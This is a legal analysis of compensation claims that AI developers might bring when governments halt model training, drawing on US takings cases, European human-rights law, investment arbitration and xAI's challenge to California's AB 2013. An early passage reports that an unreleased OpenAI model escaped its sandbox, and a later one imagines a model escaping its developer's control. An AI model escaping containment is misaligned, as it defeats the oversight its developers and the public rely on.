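# Compensation claims by AI developers whose training is halted: takings law and investment arbitration

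## What a halted AI developer could claim, and against whom

If a government orders a developer to stop training an AI model, the developer may demand compensation from it. The developer can bring the claim in a domestic court, a human-rights court or, if it is a foreign investor, an international arbitration tribunal. None of these has decided such a case yet, so lawyers reason from older disputes in which a state stopped or restricted a lawful business and the owner sought compensation, such as those over nuclear power stations and cigarette packets.

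To train a model, a developer passes very large amounts of text and other data through it to set its internal numerical values (its parameters), using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A *halt* is a government order or law that stops a developer from starting or continuing training, temporarily or permanently. The government may act on its own assessment of the risk or on an *international finding*, a conclusion by an international body that a danger exists or that a model has crossed a threshold. In both cases, the developer's claim is against the state that issued the halt. The international body would not normally pay, because international organisations generally have immunity from suit in national courts and an investment treaty binds only its parties. Whether the body's finding helps the state defend the claim is unsettled.

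### What a halt stops and what it leaves

OpenAI has already paused training voluntarily. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, described two concerns, a security incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in the company's own safety framework. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that a pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI has nobody to sue for a pause it chose, but a government order would cause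 much the same losses.

Some of those losses are running costs, such as rent on a leased data centre and payments under power contracts, which are due whether or not anything is training. But the developer may still have a use for the chips. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI had closed its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier to new subscribers because use of Astra was straining its computing capacity. A developer in that position could move chips from the halted run to paying customers, and a government defending a claim would point this out.

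The unfinished model is harder to classify. Developers save copies of the parameters during training, so a run that stops for six months can in principle resume from the last copy, although competitors in other countries may have overtaken the developer by then. After a permanent ban, the copy may have no lawful use. The developer could also claim for contracts it can no longer perform and for the revenue it expected from a model that does not exist. That revenue is probably the largest figure in any claim and the easiest to dispute, and valuing it is a separate problem.

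A developer ordered to halt training can still sell its existing models unless the order covers them too. This matters because American courts and investment tribunals both measure a loss against what the owner still has. A developer with a healthy business in existing models has therefore suffered only a partial loss, though perhaps a large one.

### Three routes to payment

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows the government to take private property for public use but requires it to pay just compensation. Any owner can sue, including a foreign company with property in the country. Claims above $10,000 against the federal government go to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, which awards money but leaves the halt in force. A developer that wants to resume training has to sue in an ordinary federal court on some other ground, for instance that an agency exceeded its statutory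 powers. To get compensation, a developer must first show that a *taking* happened, which is difficult when the company keeps its chips and its parameters. American courts have separate tests for such a *regulatory taking*, in which a rule leaves the owner in possession but restricts use very severely.

The remedy differs under other constitutions. In Germany, for example, the owner first challenges the law. The Federal Constitutional Court can declare a statute incompatible with the guarantee of property, and the legislature must then amend it, providing compensation if necessary.

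In Europe, a developer could also bring a human-rights claim under Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the peaceful enjoyment of possessions and covers companies as well as people. The claimant's nationality is irrelevant, so an American developer with a data centre in Norway could rely on it against Norway. The company must first exhaust its remedies in the Norwegian courts, and then has four months to apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The court considers whether the interference was lawful, served the general interest and struck a fair balance between the public and the owner. It leaves governments a wide *margin of appreciation*, or room for judgment, on economic policy. Outright deprivation without reasonable payment normally fails the test, but a restriction on use can pass without any payment. Future income counts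 as a possession only once the company has earned it or has an enforceable claim to it, so most of the expected revenue of an untrained model would not count. The court can declare a violation and award money, which it calls just satisfaction, but it cannot annul the halt.

The European Union is not a party to the Convention. A developer challenging a European Commission order would go to the EU's own courts in Luxembourg, which can annul the order but award damages only for a sufficiently serious breach of the law.

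Only foreign investors can bring an *investment treaty* claim. In these treaties, two or more states promise to treat each other's investors in certain ways, and usually let those investors sue directly. Mehranvar (2026), in *Ending Investor-State Dispute Settlement Mechanisms*, counts over 2,600 treaties that allow such suits and more than 1,460 known cases by the end of 2025. Three arbitrators typically hear the case, and most treaties do not require the investor to go to the domestic courts first. The remedy is almost always money. The convention that governs ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, requires member states to enforce an award's financial obligations as they would a judgment of their own courts, but does not require them to strike down the losing state's law.

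Who qualifies depends on the treaty, and many developers will have no treaty to invoke against the state that ordered the halt. Those that do must also have an investment in that state's territory. Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi (2026), in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, expect data centres to meet the usual criteria, which are a contribution of money or assets, risk, a certain duration and, before ICSID tribunals, a contribution to the host economy. Source code and other digital assets probably qualify under broadly worded treaties, though no tribunal has confirmed this. Location is a harder problem for AI companies, which often train their models at or near headquarters and only sell access abroad. In *Apotex v. United States*, the tribunal held that a drug maker's work in Canada, done in order to sell in the United States, was not an investment in the United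 States. Other tribunals have been more generous and have looked at economic effects inside the host state. A developer with a data centre in the halting state is well placed to meet the territorial requirement, but one with only subscribers there may count as a trader with no treaty claim.

Mehranvar wants to abolish this third route, partly because the threat of a claim deters governments from regulating. New Zealand, for example, delayed its plain-packaging law for tobacco while Philip Morris was suing Australia. Lightfoot and colleagues, two of whom practise at the law firm Cooley, consider the route a legitimate protection against arbitrary treatment and forecast more claims from technology companies. They concede that such companies have brought few claims so far and that the results are mixed.

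### The concepts an investment tribunal would apply

*Expropriation* can be direct or indirect. In *Sedelmayer v. Russia*, the tribunal found a direct expropriation after a presidential decree ordered the transfer of a building that a joint venture had a long-term right to use. *Indirect expropriation* leaves title unchanged but substantially deprives the investor of the investment's value or use. Lightfoot and colleagues give the example of *Manolium v. Belarus*, in which unlawful tax and enforcement measures ended with the confiscation of a half-built construction project. A halted AI developer would keep the files of its half-trained model, whereas Belarus took the construction project. Duration also matters. A one-week block on a website probably falls short of expropriation, and a pause in training would have to last long enough to do more than delay the work.

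The state's main defence is its *police powers*, the authority to regulate for health, safety and public order. If it uses them in good faith, without discrimination and with due process, it owes no compensation, even when an investor loses heavily. The Dutch government invoked national security when it issued an emergency order against Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker that now threatens an $8 billion treaty claim. The two sides dispute whether that order was legitimate regulation or overreach. On AI, Lightfoot and colleagues think claims are unlikely to succeed where a government restricts a technology that threatens its citizens' lives, even if the risks are untested and need further investigation. They think claims are more likely to succeed where the restriction shields domestic competitors.

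A government can also plead necessity, which excuses a breach of the treaty. It must then prove that an essential interest faced a grave and imminent peril and that its act was the only way to protect that interest. An international finding might be strong evidence of the peril, but it would be weaker evidence that the government had to stop the run, because closer monitoring or tighter security might have been enough. States usually fail to prove that they had no other option.

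The broader standard of *fair and equitable treatment*, found in almost 95% of investment treaties, protects investors from arbitrary conduct and unfair procedure. Uber invoked it in a formal notice of dispute in December 2019, after Colombia banned its ride-hailing service. A Colombian appeals court revoked the ban a few months later, and Uber never registered an arbitration. A company that wants to keep operating can gain more from overturning a ban in local courts than from damages awarded years later.

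Many tribunals read this standard as protecting some reliance on the law or on official assurances, which they call an investor's *legitimate expectations*. Neustar, an American company that ran Colombia's ".co" internet domain under a ten-year concession, argued that it had met the conditions for a second term. Colombia put the contract out to tender, and the tribunal decided for Colombia. *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations* (Eftekhar 2026) suggests that a company that invested where no AI rules existed could base a claim on strict rules introduced later. That looks optimistic for a halt, because tribunals have repeatedly held that no investor can expect the law to stay the same, and an absence of rules is a much weaker basis for a claim than a licence or a written promise.

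Developers' own statements further weaken the argument. According to Constantin, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier laboratory should make the same commitment. A company that has asked for limits can hardly claim to be surprised by them. It could still object that it asked for limits shared by its rivals, and that an order stopping only its own training is different.

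### Powers and proposals in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest power in force. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the EU market, The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Article 93 of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, also covers withdrawing or recalling a model. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission has no clear authority to stop a training run. But closing the market to the finished model would remove much of the reason to train it.

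The most drastic US measure is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 and which has not become law. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on less capable systems. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes these as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin at once and have no fixed end date, lasting until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, so developers could also lose revenue from existing models. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. An owner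 whose model the government destroys has a far stronger argument for compensation than one who must wait, but the government would first argue that the model's danger justified destroying it.

*To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), a bill Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop construction until Congress legislates on the dangers of AI. It would affect builders and landlords before it affected any training run.

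The remaining arrangements are voluntary. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Laboratories would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin notes that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or specify a consequence for a laboratory that ignores it.

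None of these measures provides for compensation. The AI Act has no scheme for paying a provider whose model leaves the market. The sponsors' summary of the American ban lists prison terms of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty", but no compensation. The accord and OpenAI's proposal rest on consent, so there is no government order to compensate for. But a developer can still have a claim when a statute does not mention compensation. The Fifth Amendment applies whether or not Congress mentions payment, and a state cannot use its own legislation to excuse the breach of a treaty. In Germany, the omission can even count against the government, because a law that expropriates must itself provide for compensation.

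No international body yet has a mandate to issue a finding that obliges states to halt AI training. The UN Security Council can bind member states when it identifies a threat to peace, but it has not used that power against AI training. The scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in 2025 publishes assessments but may not prescribe policy.

If a future treaty did create such a body, much would depend on whether its findings were binding. A government that halts a run to comply with a binding finding can argue that it had no choice, and the developer can reply that the government chose to join the treaty and the developer did not. Findings that only recommend action leave the decision with the state, as do the temporary recommendations that the World Health Organization issues when it declares an international health emergency. A government that follows a recommendation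 has to defend the halt as its own policy, but it can cite the finding to the tribunal as outside evidence that the danger was real and the safety rationale was not a pretext.

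## American takings law and four government halts

An American court would begin with what the government did to the developer's property, not with the reason for the halt, international or otherwise. If the government occupied or appropriated the property, it must pay. If it only restricted how the owner could use the property, the owner must satisfy one of two stricter tests, and most owners fail. A training halt looks like a restriction. The closest decided cases concern a building moratorium at Lake Tahoe, the wartime closure of gold mines, a nuclear plant that never got its licence and the pandemic ban on evictions. Only the landlords have succeeded, by persuading an appeals court that the eviction ban amounted to an appropriation.

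### The tests in order

Courts require the government to pay whenever it physically appropriates property, even briefly. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a California regulation that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) applied it to a federal order that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, and settled that movable goods get the same protection from appropriation as land. A government that seized a developer's chips would therefore owe their value.

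Although the raisin growers won, the Supreme Court accepted that the government could have banned the sale of raisins or capped production without any physical taking, as Judge Prost (2024) recounts in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States*. The growers might have lost just as much money that way. A halt that leaves the chips and files with the developer is much closer to a production cap than to a seizure of the crop.

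The next test comes from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and two years later the state banned permanent buildings on them. The trial judge found that the lots had become worthless. The Supreme Court held that a regulation which eliminates all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, however good the state's reasons, unless the owner never had a right to that use in the first place. The owner has no such right if the state's existing law of property and nuisance already prohibited it. (A nuisance, roughly, is a use of property that unreasonably harms the neighbours or the public.)

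*Rith Energy, Inc. v. United States* applied that exception to a halted coal mine. Surface mining had a "high probability" of sending acid drainage into an aquifer, and the court held that state law gave the company no right to do this. The exception applied even though federal officials, rather than the state, had stopped the mine.

A government that relied on the exception against an AI developer would have to show that ordinary nuisance law already prohibited the training run. A legislature's declaration that training is dangerous would not be enough, because the *Lucas* majority refused to let states avoid paying compensation just by asserting a harm. An international finding could serve as evidence of the danger, much as the drainage evidence did for the mine. But judges are used to nuisances that will probably harm someone, so a finding that training carries a small chance of a very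 large catastrophe might not help much.

It is doubtful whether the total-loss rule in *Lucas* protects anything except land. The majority wrote that owners of personal property, unlike landowners, ought to expect that new regulation might make their property worthless. The Court repeated the point in *Horne*, even as it extended the rule on physical appropriation to raisins. Lower-court judges have disagreed with each other about the limit. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser 2026) describes a tobacco case in which one judge applied the *Lucas* rule to secret formulas and another would have confined it to land. For a halted developer, the question may matter only for the unfinished model, since the chips and the data centre would still have other uses.

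Courts therefore decide most claims under the balancing test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978). The city's landmarks commission had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of the station. The Supreme Court found no taking, partly because the owner could keep running the station as before and earn a reasonable return. Courts now weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations and the "character" of the government's action. The last factor concerns how closely the action resembles an ordinary compulsory purchase, and Musser calls its meaning "often mysterious". Ethan Blevins of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a property-rights group, surveyed more than 200 state-court cases on regulatory takings and found that owners almost always lost, according to Multifamily Dive, a trade publication for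 landlords.

Much depends on what the court compares the loss with. The owners in *Penn Central* argued that the air above the station was separate property, all of which they had lost, but the Court considered the whole site. A developer would similarly argue that its property was the single unfinished model, and the government would respond that the court should also count the company's other models and the chips.

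### The Lake Tahoe moratorium

In August 1981 the agency that plans development around Lake Tahoe, on the California-Nevada border, stopped nearly all building on the most sensitive land while it wrote a new regional plan. Run-off from construction was feeding algae and clouding the lake. The ban lasted 32 months. Several hundred people who had bought lots for houses sued, and the trial judge found that they had temporarily lost all economic use of their land.

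The owners relied on *Lucas* to argue that the 32 months were a distinct piece of their property, and that the agency had taken all of it. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 6–3 in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The majority reasoned that the owners' theory would make every delay a total taking of the period it covered, including an ordinary wait for a building permit. It also reasoned that a temporary ban could not make land valueless, because the value would return when the ban ended. It worried that automatic payment would push officials to rush their planning or skip moratoria.

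Under the majority opinion, a moratorium can still require compensation. The majority wrote that a ban of more than a year may deserve special scepticism. Owners can also still bring a *Penn Central* claim, which the Tahoe owners had not pursued on appeal. Chief Justice Rehnquist, in dissent, counted the ban as nearly six years because a court order had blocked building after the moratorium expired. He saw little difference for an owner between a long temporary ban and a permanent one.

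A pause in AI training while a new agency writes its rules, as the Sanders and Casar bill proposes, would look much like the Tahoe moratorium. The developer's best reply is to challenge the majority's assumption that property recovers its value once a moratorium ends. A half-trained model, unlike a building lot, may be obsolete after 32 months. If the developer can prove this, the pause has destroyed the asset and not just delayed its use. The developer would still have to establish that *Lucas* covers such property, which is in doubt, or show under *Penn Central* that the loss was severe for the company as a whole.

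### The gold mines

In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered American gold mines to close. It wanted skilled miners and equipment to move to mines that produced copper and other scarce metals, and did not consider gold dangerous. It did not order the miners to go anywhere in particular. The closure lasted until the summer of 1945, and the owners later sued for compensation for the lost use of their mines.

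The Court of Claims found a taking, but the Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). The government had made the owners temporarily stop using the mines but had not occupied or used them itself, and the majority considered a temporary economic restriction minor beside the other sacrifices of a war. Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that the order had closed a lawful business so that the government could obtain its workers, and that compensation should not depend on whether officials had formally taken possession.

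The case would help a government that halted training for reasons other than the model's danger, such as freeing electricity or chips for military use. It would help less if officials then requisitioned the chips, because that would be an appropriation. The Court also decided the case in wartime, before it had developed the *Penn Central* factors. A peacetime government would find it harder to call the closure of a large industry a minor sacrifice.

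### The Barnwell reprocessing plant

The dispute over a nuclear plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, is the closest American precedent. It involved a costly private project, a technology with military uses, years of official encouragement and a president who stopped the project for the sake of an international agreement. The plant was to separate uranium and plutonium from spent power-station fuel for reuse, but plutonium can also be used to make bombs.

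Congress had opened the nuclear industry to private companies in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Under the Act, a company needed a permit to build a plant and then, once the plant was complete, a licence to operate it. The regulator could not grant the operating licence if operation would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety. Congress passed the law despite complaints from witnesses that a company might spend heavily on a plant and then be refused permission to run it.

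Officials then spent two decades trying to get companies to build reprocessing plants. Judge Yannello's trial court decision in *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* describes their efforts. The Atomic Energy Commission had promised electricity companies that it would deal with their spent fuel, and it wanted private industry to take over the job. In 1956 it offered reprocessors access to its laboratories and a first supply of fuel. It suggested partners for the joint venture that became Allied-General, gave a predecessor a contract to manage a government plant in Idaho so that it could learn the work, and helped arrange the transfer of federal land for the site. As late as April 1976, another federal agency agreed to lend the company uranium oxide to start up the plant. For the purposes of the ruling, the government conceded that all this amounted to "inducement".

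It had also given warnings. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1988) points out that the Supreme Court held in 1961 that the holder of a construction permit builds at its own risk and may lose everything. Allied-General got its permit in December 1970 and began work two months later. When new environmental rules threatened to interrupt construction in 1971, the company asked to continue, and the Commission agreed on the condition that the company bear the risk.

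India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reprocessing plant. By 1976 French and West German companies were negotiating to sell reprocessing technology to Pakistan and Brazil. In April 1977 President Carter announced that the United States would indefinitely defer commercial reprocessing, and he sponsored an international study of alternatives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing, asked the White House for its views and ended most of the licensing proceedings that December. The Commission explained in 1978 that nobody would take the United States' concern about plutonium seriously if it reprocessed fuel at home while asking other countries not to.

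Allied-General and other companies challenged the decision and lost. A federal appeals court held in 1979 that the Commission could pause its proceedings, even if one reason was to avoid obstructing the president's diplomacy. It added that the Commission could not use an open-ended moratorium to reject applications without ever deciding them. The international study's report came out in March 1980, but the White House still opposed resuming licensing. President Reagan lifted the ban in October 1981, but the Commission never reopened the proceedings, and Allied-General never formally asked it to. The company sued for $500 million in March 1983.

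For the purposes of the ruling, both sides accepted that the government had used the plant as a "bargaining chip" in negotiations with other countries. No agency or court had found that the plant itself would be unsafe. The company thought its strongest point was that the government had therefore sacrificed a private asset for a diplomatic goal that benefited everyone, so everyone should pay.

Yannello dismissed the claim as premature, because the Commission had never refused the licence, and he would not treat years of silence as a refusal. He also held that the company would lose even if the claim were ripe, because it had built the plant under a statute that made operation depend on national security, and that condition had never changed. Allied-General argued that nobody could have foreseen a decision based on the spread of technology abroad. Yannello found this inconsistent with a claim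 for compensation. If the Commission had exceeded its statute, the company should have challenged the legality of the decision in another court, and if it had not, the company had been on notice of the risk. He compared the company to makers of diet food who invest in an artificial sweetener and lose their money when researchers link it to cancer.

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for such claims, went further in 1988 and ended the case. By the Justice Department's account, it gave two independent reasons. The first was that, under the police power, nobody has a protected right to use property in a way that endangers the public, and the government had acted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The second rested on the licensing scheme. Given the novelty of fission and its "fearsome effect" in war, the court would not assume that the government had given up its freedom to respond to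 an unforeseen danger. The judges called the years of official encouragement "jawboning". Officials had urged the company to build but had never promised it a licence, and without a promise or a contract the government did not have to pay. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Part of this reasoning is now weaker. *Lucas*, decided four years later, limited a state's ability to avoid payment simply by describing a use as harmful, at least where a landowner has lost all economically beneficial use of the land. The licensing argument is stronger, although the Supreme Court held in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) that a rule does not automatically defeat a claim because it predates the owner's title. The existing rule is still relevant to what the owner could reasonably expect.

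An AI developer's best chance of distinguishing Barnwell lies in what it expected when it invested. Allied-General knew from the start that it would need an operating licence, whereas American AI developers have built their data centres without any federal licence for training, and no regulator told them to proceed at their own risk. Government lawyers would point to the companies' own safety documents and calls for limits, but these are weaker evidence of what a developer expected than a statute that bans operation without permission. If Congress passed a licensing law, later investments would carry the same risk as the Barnwell plant, and training runs already under way would be a harder case.

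Government encouragement would help a developer's takings claim less than the developer might hope. Speeches about winning the AI race, access to federal land and help with power connections would all resemble what Allied-General received. Only a specific commitment would clearly be different. Yannello contrasted Allied-General's case with *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the government had expressly promised by statute to keep a company's data secret for a period, and the Supreme Court held that breaking the promise could be a taking.

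Barnwell also bears on halts with an international purpose. Carter acted before the study he had sponsored produced any result, so the government won without an international finding to support it. The Atomic Energy Act protected the government because the statute's reference to the "common defense and security" was broad enough to include diplomacy about plutonium. A finding by an international body would give a modern government better evidence of the danger than Carter had, but it would not by itself put developers on notice as the Act did. An AI licensing statute that required the regulator to consider such findings would put anyone who invested after its passage on notice. Whether a treaty could displace the Fifth Amendment altogether is a separate constitutional question.

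### The pandemic eviction ban

In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a federal agency, stopped landlords nationwide from evicting tenants who had not paid their rent. The CDC reasoned that evicted people would crowd into shared housing and spread COVID-19. Tenants still owed the rent. Congress extended the order by a month, and the CDC then renewed it several times. In August 2021 the Supreme Court let a lower court's ruling against the ban take effect. The CDC had relied on an old statute about measures such as fumigation, and the Court thought the landlords were "virtually certain" to win their argument that the agency had exceeded its powers.

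Meanwhile, a group of landlords had claimed compensation for the CDC's eviction ban. The government replied that it owed nothing because the CDC had no authority to issue the ban, and the Court of Federal Claims agreed. The Federal Circuit reversed 2–1 in August 2024. Judge Prost, writing for the majority, held that an unlawful act can still be "authorized" for takings purposes if officials carried out their normal duties in good faith and Congress had not clearly forbidden what they did. The CDC's job was to prevent the spread of disease between states, and the government had defended the ban in court for months. It could not now avoid payment by arguing that the ban had been illegal.

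Prost then held that the landlords had described a physical taking, because a landlord who cannot remove a non-paying tenant has lost the right to exclude people from the property. The farmers in *Cedar Point* lost the same right when they had to admit union organisers. The government pointed out that the landlords had invited their tenants in. Prost answered that an invitation can end, and that the ban had forced owners to keep housing people who had stopped paying.

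Judge Dyk's dissent relied on more than a century of Supreme Court decisions which, in his view, rule out payment for acts beyond an agency's statutory powers and leave owners to seek an injunction instead. He also warned that the liability could exceed $50 billion. The full Federal Circuit refused to rehear the case in June 2025, by seven votes to three. Judge Raymond Chen voted with the majority but wrote that the question deserved the Supreme Court's guidance, according to the Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2025). The government obtained an extension until November 3, 2025, to seek Supreme Court review but let the deadline pass, according to *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025), a report for the landlords' trade association. The decision therefore binds the Court of Federal Claims unless the Federal Circuit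 or the Supreme Court changes the rule in another case.

By spring 2026 the two sides were discussing a settlement. The landlords' lawyer, John McDermott, told Multifamily Dive that he was assuming about $1 billion for roughly 1,800 landlords. The two sides were still arguing about how long the ban had effectively lasted, because the courts were so congested afterwards that an owner might wait six months for a hearing. An AI developer could make a similar argument if it took months to reassemble the staff and computing capacity for an interrupted training run.

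For AI, the ruling on authority matters more than the ruling on physical taking. A president who wanted to halt training quickly might have to rely on a statute that Congress wrote for something else. If a court later struck the order down, *Darby* would let the developer seek compensation for the lost time, provided the officials had acted in good faith. The outcome would be different if Congress had explicitly refused to allow a halt. Prost distinguished an earlier case in which the military wanted land that Congress had twice declined to let it acquire. The landowner could not recover for a taking because the officials had acted against Congress's stated wishes. A bill's failure to pass is weaker evidence of those wishes than a direct refusal.

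The developer would still have to prove a taking, which would be harder for it than for the landlords in *Darby*. They expressly gave up any claim for a regulatory taking and relied entirely on the presence of unwanted occupants, whereas a training halt does not place anyone in the data centre. An order that gave outsiders a continuing right to enter, or made the developer hand over its parameters, would be closer to *Darby*, although the *Cedar Point* majority said that ordinary health and safety inspections would generally not be takings.

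### Lost contracts and government contracts

A halt would also hurt companies that never received the order, such as chip suppliers, data-centre landlords and customers waiting for the new model. They would usually get no compensation under *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate well below the market price, but lost the benefit of it when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire production during the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government had appropriated the steel but had only frustrated Omnia's contract, which was not a taking. If every frustrated contract were a taking, almost any wartime order would lead to many compensation claims.

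The Barnwell litigation included a claim of this kind. NL Industries had built an expensive fleet to carry spent fuel to the plant, and the fleet became useless when the plant did not open. Nichols (1988), in *NL Industries, Inc. v. the United States*, agreed with the trial judge that *Omnia* was enough to defeat the takings claim, because losing a customer is not a taking. The same rule would limit the halted developer's own claim for sales contracts it could no longer fulfil, at least if the government had not targeted those contracts. NL Industries had also alleged that the government broke an implied contract with it, and the appeals court left that claim for the trial judge.

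An express contract with the government is a better basis for a claim. In *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast v. United States* (2000), two oil companies had paid $156 million for leases that gave them the right to explore for oil off North Carolina, subject to permits under existing law. In 1990 Congress barred the Interior Department from approving any exploration plan there for at least 13 months. The Supreme Court held that the government had repudiated the leases and had to return the money. The companies did not need to show that they would have received the permits or found any oil.

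This avoided the problem that defeated Allied-General, which had several government contracts but none that promised it a licence. The oil companies had bought a promise that the government would consider their plans under particular rules, and Congress changed the rules. A developer would therefore need a contract about the training itself, such as one in which an agency paid for a model and promised to let the work proceed. An ordinary contract to supply an existing chatbot would be little help. Federal contracts also commonly let the government terminate for its own convenience and pay only for work already done, not for the profit the company expected on the rest.

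The government has a further defence if the halt applies to everyone. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man bought silk from one federal agency and lost money when another agency's rail embargo delayed the shipment. The Supreme Court held that the government was not liable as a contractor for public and general acts it had taken as a lawmaker. A moratorium on all large training runs might qualify, but an order that singled out the developer's project probably would not.

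### Emergencies

In an emergency the government can sometimes destroy property without paying. In December 1941, as Japanese troops approached Manila, the American army blew up oil terminals there so the enemy could not use them. It paid the companies for fuel and vehicles but not for the terminals. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to pay for the terminals, treating their loss as one of the misfortunes of war. Judges have long accepted a similar rule in peacetime when officials pull down houses to stop a fire from spreading.

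Musser suggests that AI regulators might invoke the emergency exception, but stresses that nobody knows whether courts would extend it. Courts might do so if a model had escaped its developer's control and officials had to delete copies within hours. They seem much less likely to do so for a precautionary halt that lasts months, because the government would have time to pass a law and decide who should bear the cost, which the army in Manila did not. An international finding that a danger was imminent would support the exception, but a finding that training beyond some threshold might become dangerous would suggest that the halt was ordinary regulation.

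### What a developer can ask for

The Court of Federal Claims cannot lift a halt, and it hears compensation claims on the assumption that the halt was valid. Yannello refused to consider whether the Barnwell moratorium was improper, because Congress had given that question to other courts. A federal statute also bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a case while the plaintiff has an earlier suit pending elsewhere on substantially the same facts. The developer may therefore have to finish challenging the halt before claiming compensation, and it has only six years to bring the claim.

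Compensation may also be less than the developer hopes for. Just compensation normally means the market value of what the government took. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the army acquired a family's land, and the family could not re-establish its business elsewhere. The Supreme Court allowed payment for the land but not for the business. On that reasoning, a developer whose chips the government seized might recover the market value of the chips but not the revenue it expected from the model being trained on them.

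Courts rarely issue an injunction on the ground that a federal measure is an uncompensated taking, since the owner can sue for the money afterwards, as the Supreme Court repeated in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019). The major exception is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during a labour dispute. As Prost notes, the Court doubted that the companies could recover for an unlawful seizure and thought their losses "difficult, if not incapable, of measurement". A developer that had fallen months behind its foreign rivals could describe its losses in the same way. But the steel companies got their mills back because the president had no power to seize them, and a developer that wants to resume training would have to prove that the order to stop was also issued without legal power.

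## xAI's takings claim and what an AI developer owns

Elon Musk's xAI, a large AI developer, has already brought a takings claim, though over a disclosure rule rather than a halt. On December 29, 2025, it sued California's attorney general to block AB 2013, a state law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI argued that this information is its property and that forced publication would take it. The argument has failed so far, but any claim over a halt would also have to address first which of an AI company's assets count as property.

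### The challenge to AB 2013

AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022. The summary it requires must address twelve topics, including the sources and size of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer cleaned them. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) points out that the law makes no exception for trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claimed trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. The company argued that a rival that learned the sources would immediately acquire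 any data it lacked.

xAI's bolder theory was that disclosure is a per se taking, meaning one that requires payment whatever the state's reasons. The owner of a trade secret has little except the right to keep others out, and xAI compared losing that right to the farmers' loss in *Cedar Point*. It also relied on *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), in which suppliers held liens on unfinished boats and the government made the liens unenforceable by taking title to the boats. The Supreme Court found a taking even though nobody had acquired the liens themselves.

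Hattingh knows of no case in which a company has won on this theory over a trade secret. A per se taking normally puts property into someone else's hands, whereas publishing a secret destroys it for everyone. *Armstrong* is only a partial answer to this objection, because the government there ended up with boats free of debt. California could also argue that disclosure is a condition of selling in its market, which developers are free to leave. That argument is weaker for models that companies released before the law existed.

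The company's second theory was a regulatory taking under *Penn Central*. xAI said it had started building models in early 2023, before AB 2013 was introduced in January 2024, and had relied on state and federal laws that protect trade secrets. It added that publication would help competitors far more than consumers, who care mainly about how well a model performs. Hattingh replies that consumers and researchers could use the information to find biases or to assess the risk that someone had planted harmful data. He also doubts that a company entering such a new industry could reasonably have expected no regulation. In a footnote, xAI reserved the right to ask the Supreme Court to overrule *Penn Central*, which would remove the test that most halted developers would face.

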